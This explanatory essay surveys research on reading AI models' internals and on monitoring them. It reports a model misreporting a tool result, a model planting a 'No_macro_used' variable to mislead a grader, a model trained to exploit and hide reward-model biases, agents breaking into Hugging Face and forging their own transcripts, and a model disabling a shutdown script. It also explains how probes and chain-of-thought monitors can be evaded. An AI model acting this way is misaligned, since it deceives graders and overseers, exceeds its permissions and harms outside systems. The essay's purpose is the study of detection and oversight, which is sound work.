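A natural language autoencoder has two parts, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a prompt to describe an activation vector, with the vector itself in place of one token, and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor estimates the vector from these paragraphs alone. Its copy of the model is cut off at the layer the vector came from, with a learned linear map added at the end.

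If h is the original vector and ĥ the rebuilt one, training minimizes the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The score is

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Suppose the average is (0, 0), one activation is (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstructor produces (0.9, 0.4). The squared error is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, compared with 1 for guessing the average, so this one activation would score 0.75.

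Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor on another Claude model's summaries of text snippets, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. They then trained the two together, rewarding the verbalizer for descriptions that helped the reconstructor get closer to the original. This raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions still left out 20 to 40% of the variation.

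The objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text while their scores went up. The two parts could in principle also learn a shared code hidden inside ordinary sentences. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the words.

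### Claude Opus 4.6 in other languages

Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early training versions of that model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the prompt mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. The word "vodka" probably didn't cause the switch, because the verbalizer's descriptions already referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned that language well before the model switched to it.

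The team suspected that the training data contained faulty examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. They searched the data and found such examples. This is some of the best evidence for the method, because the descriptions led to a prediction that the researchers could check outside the model.

In another case, the model had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. An evaluator with only the transcript could see the misreporting but not its cause. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for "ends with 91" were already active on the original problem.

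The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. That reading is reasonable, but the lack of earlier mentions is only weak evidence against planning, because the descriptions leave out part of every activation.

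A later audit of Claude Mythos Preview found a more worrying case. The instructions for one task prohibited macros, but the model used one anyway and put a variable called "No_macro_used", set to true, at the top of its script. According to the descriptions, this was a way to mislead whoever graded the work. The written output did not mention a grader.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions captured what caused the model's output. They returned to the rhyme of "grab it" and "rabbit", edited a description to refer to a mouse, and ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two rebuilt vectors to the model's internal state at the line break. When they scaled the difference up enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the ends of the lines, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only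 about half the time, and some lines were odd.

### Suspicions the model didn't voice

The team then looked for evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 across 16 sets of tests. For each transcript they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, generated a description for each, and counted the transcript as aware if any description clearly referred to a test. By this measure the model was aware in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 sets, and on seven of those ten it never said it suspected a test.

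For comparison, they applied the measure to 50 transcripts of ordinary work with Anthropic's coding assistant. It flagged two, both about designing tests. The measure counts a transcript as aware if any of 50 descriptions mentions a test, so it is sensitive to rare mistakes. If each description had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly mentioning a test, and the mistakes were unrelated, about 5% of transcripts would still count as aware.

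No one can observe what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the measure by changing conditions that ought to affect the belief. The measure rose when they pushed the activations towards awareness of tests and fell when they pushed them away, on all six sets where they tried both. When they rewrote prompts to look more realistic, it fell or stayed the same on all eleven sets, though some of the differences could be chance. These results support using the measure to compare two tests, but they don't show that a reading of 20% corresponds to a 20% belief. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the measure showed less awareness than the model voiced, because it sampled only 50 tokens of a long response.

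Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test would be simpler, but the question might prompt it to notice clues it had overlooked, and a deceptive model might lie. The verbalizer processes one activation at a time, so it has less opportunity to draw new conclusions from the whole conversation.

### The deliberately misaligned model

Anthropic also had a model whose hidden aim was already known, from the 2025 auditing game. This version of Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study listing 52 biases of reward models, which are the models that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this.

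When Anthropic's agents played this game before, they depended on searching the training data. This time, agents that could chat with the model and read descriptions of its activations sometimes found the root cause without that data. In a typical success, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions that called this a known reward-model bias, some of which mentioned the Oxford study. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text as the verbalizer didn't reliably help.

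This is an advance for auditors who can't see the training data, but it has limits. The descriptions named the bias when they came from a layer just before the middle of the model, but not from one two-thirds of the way through. They didn't help the agents find many more of the individual habits. When agents could search just the early training data, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well and the descriptions added nothing.

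The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had also absorbed the Oxford study. Some of what it wrote may have come from its own weights and not from the activation it was describing. An auditor who wants to know what the model has learned can use the clue in either case, but the source matters for finding out what the model was computing at that moment.

### Invented details

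The descriptions also contain many false statements. For example, the verbalizer wrongly described a text about Korean historical records as referring to a particular source. Statements about general themes are right more often than statements about names or quotations, and a statement that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Deleting true statements worsens the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect varies too much to tell whether an individual statement is true. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the reconstruction improved.

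Researchers can check statements about the text by reading it, but they want the method for statements about what the model believes or intends, which they can't check this way. The earlier theorem about flexible maps suggests a similar problem here, because a whole language model is an extremely flexible map. It could infer something and describe it as if the activation contained it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses to test by other means.

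The method also takes a lot of compute. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens. The team considers this impractical for much longer transcripts, which agents often produce.

### The Jacobian lens

A second method from Anthropic, the Jacobian lens of July 2026, takes less compute and is more constrained. It gives a list of tokens for the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. In the Dallas example, the lens might list "Texas" at a middle layer, before the model outputs "Austin".

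As in the analysis of recurrent networks, a Jacobian describes how a small change in each activation affects later ones. The effect differs at every token, so the lens averages the Jacobians from many positions. This gives a single linear map per layer, and applying it to a new activation takes one multiplication.

In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a weakness of the averaging. Suppose that, at three positions, a small rise in one activation changes the score for "Texas" by 2, 2.2 and −9, and the last figure is mostly noise. The average is −1.6, so the activation would count as evidence against "Texas". Without the noisy position, the average is 2.1. Their improved J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, this mostly means discarding the clusters with poor readings. In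 their tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

A linear map has much less capacity than a language model to add information that isn't in the activation. But a list of tokens can't easily express a thought such as "this user's first language is really Russian", and an average over many contexts can miss what an activation does in an unusual context.

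### Monitoring at scale

Companies also want to monitor models continuously, in training and in use, which requires a method that takes far less computation than writing a description of every activation. A linear probe needs only one weighted sum per reading. In September 2026, Goodfire published probes for reward hacking in *Models know when they’re reward hacking*, on a web page that also promotes the interpretability software Goodfire sells.

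Goodfire tested three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs. These figures depend on a broad definition of reward hacking. The company's examples include copying a memorized solution against instructions, recognizing an evaluation, and reasoning about hidden tests. Most people would call copying the solution cheating, but the other two could be harmless.

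The researchers found a direction in the activations by comparing simple artificial examples of code, much as Anthropic did for its sleeper agents. To see what it represented, they looked for ordinary text that activated it strongly. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another described a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, but cheated by hiding information in the maps. The direction therefore seems to represent something like gaming a measure, rather than a quirk of the code examples.

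According to Goodfire, the probes generalize well beyond their training data and catch some cases that a monitor of written reasoning misses. But the passages also show that the signal can appear when a model is only reading about cheating, so the probes might also flag an agent that reviews another program for cheating or whose instructions warn against it. The title's claim that models "know" is stronger than the evidence, which shows that a representation of cheating accompanies the behaviour.

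At least one company already monitors its models' activations routinely. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal system, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. A first layer that takes little compute makes sense when there is too much text for the other layers to process. However, probes are vulnerable to an adversary who can prepare for them. Henry cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which attackers reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, although they needed either access to the probe or control over training.

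### Reasoning without visible working

Interest in these monitors has grown partly because written reasoning has become less informative. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

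One of these properties is a model's need to write down its working. The institute had models solve mathematics problems without writing any steps, and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model tested had got beyond about 6 minutes. The times are estimates of mathematical difficulty, so they don't directly measure how elaborate a plan a model could make without writing it down.

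Written steps have been so useful to monitors because of the transformer's design. In a model with 100 layers, an answer given immediately after the question can depend on at most 100 layers of computation in sequence. If the model first writes 1,000 tokens, the sequence can be up to about 100,000 layers long, but any chain of more than 100 layers has to pass through the written text. A long computation therefore tends to leave traces that people can read. Looped models weaken this constraint because they can do more computation in sequence before each token. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) refers to a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped model.

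OpenAI had published a study of the causes about three weeks before the institute's report. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) measured how well models could reason without writing and how well they could control what their written reasoning showed. Reasoning without writing improved with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model, which is the model before any later training. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, so a perplexity of 4 corresponds to choosing among four equally likely tokens. Control over written reasoning could increase with reinforcement learning and with training on model-generated text.

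The first stage of training aims for lower perplexity, so developers can't avoid this effect just by dropping a harmful technique. draganover collects further evidence for the link and wants every leading company to publish its own figures. But Pachocki and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures are imperfect stand-ins. A model that can reason silently may still write its reasoning down, and one that can edit its reasoning when told to may never do so unprompted.

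Models seem to have quickly become better at controlling their written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little such control. By December, the institute had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content on request, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. Newer models have also become better at evading monitors, as Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) noted when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

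Training might reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's own output. It was tested on three models whose written reasoning had become less informative in different ways, such as through compression, after training with other researchers' methods. Monitoring improved in all three. The extra stage also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning was intact. But a chain of thought can carry a lot of information about an answer by stating it early, so the method could make monitoring more useful without showing how the model reached the answer.

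### What the Hugging Face transcripts settled

While taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes the breach as autonomous. Hundreds of agents took part, and by Goodfire's account they were looking for a way to get away with cheating on the test.

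Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Henry, they had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and actions, and the message board the agents had used. These records were enough to reconstruct much of what happened. They also support OpenAI's view that its current system for monitoring written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

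The physicist Barak Shoshany has cited the incident as proof that containment and monitoring don't work. Henry's reply is convincing about monitoring, since a monitoring system that was switched off can't be said to have failed. OpenAI's claim is harder to assess. Running a monitor on saved transcripts can show whether it would have raised an alarm, but the monitor's usefulness also depends on how many false alarms it raises in a normal week. A monitor that would have caught these agents also might not catch agents whose reasoning reveals less.

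The transcripts are also an imperfect record. The agents believed that a scorer would read them, and METR found that the agents had extensively researched how to forge, edit or delete them. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful forgeries, all on a small scale. METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better forgeries, which would be hard to detect from the transcripts alone.

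The motives are less certain than the actions. Written reasoning can suggest why an agent acted, but investigators would normally test that explanation by changing the conditions and running the model again. Google DeepMind's researchers did this to explain why Gemini disabled a shutdown script. In this case, METR couldn't query the main model, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's activations. Henry found no mention of "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in METR's 91 pages or OpenAI's 51.

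Henry, who builds probes, argues that the model seemed unreadable because nobody had examined its internals. Internal access would have allowed more tests, including some that don't depend on what the agents wrote. But Henry accepts that existing tools cope badly with long transcripts and many interacting agents, so the tests might not have given a clear answer. For closed models, he suggests running a smaller open model on the same text and reading its activations. This could flag suspicious content, but it would be poor evidence about the closed model's motives, since two models generally have different internal states when they process the same text.

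### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic has also had to investigate its own models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey mentions cases in which Claude and other systems attacked real people's computers or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Such investigations often depend on what a model was computing when it acted. Lindsey is also concerned that outputs and written reasoning will become less informative. He notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning.

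The team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of a model's mechanisms. It now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misbehaviour that isn't stated in the text a model produces and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier.

Lindsey thinks that as models do more reasoning without writing it down, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly. Anthropic's text descriptions of activations take too much computation to be the only such monitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to generate them for every token while a commercial model goes through reinforcement learning. They think linear probes might take little enough computation, but a probe detects only the property someone trained it to find,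 so it could miss misbehaviour nobody has anticipated.
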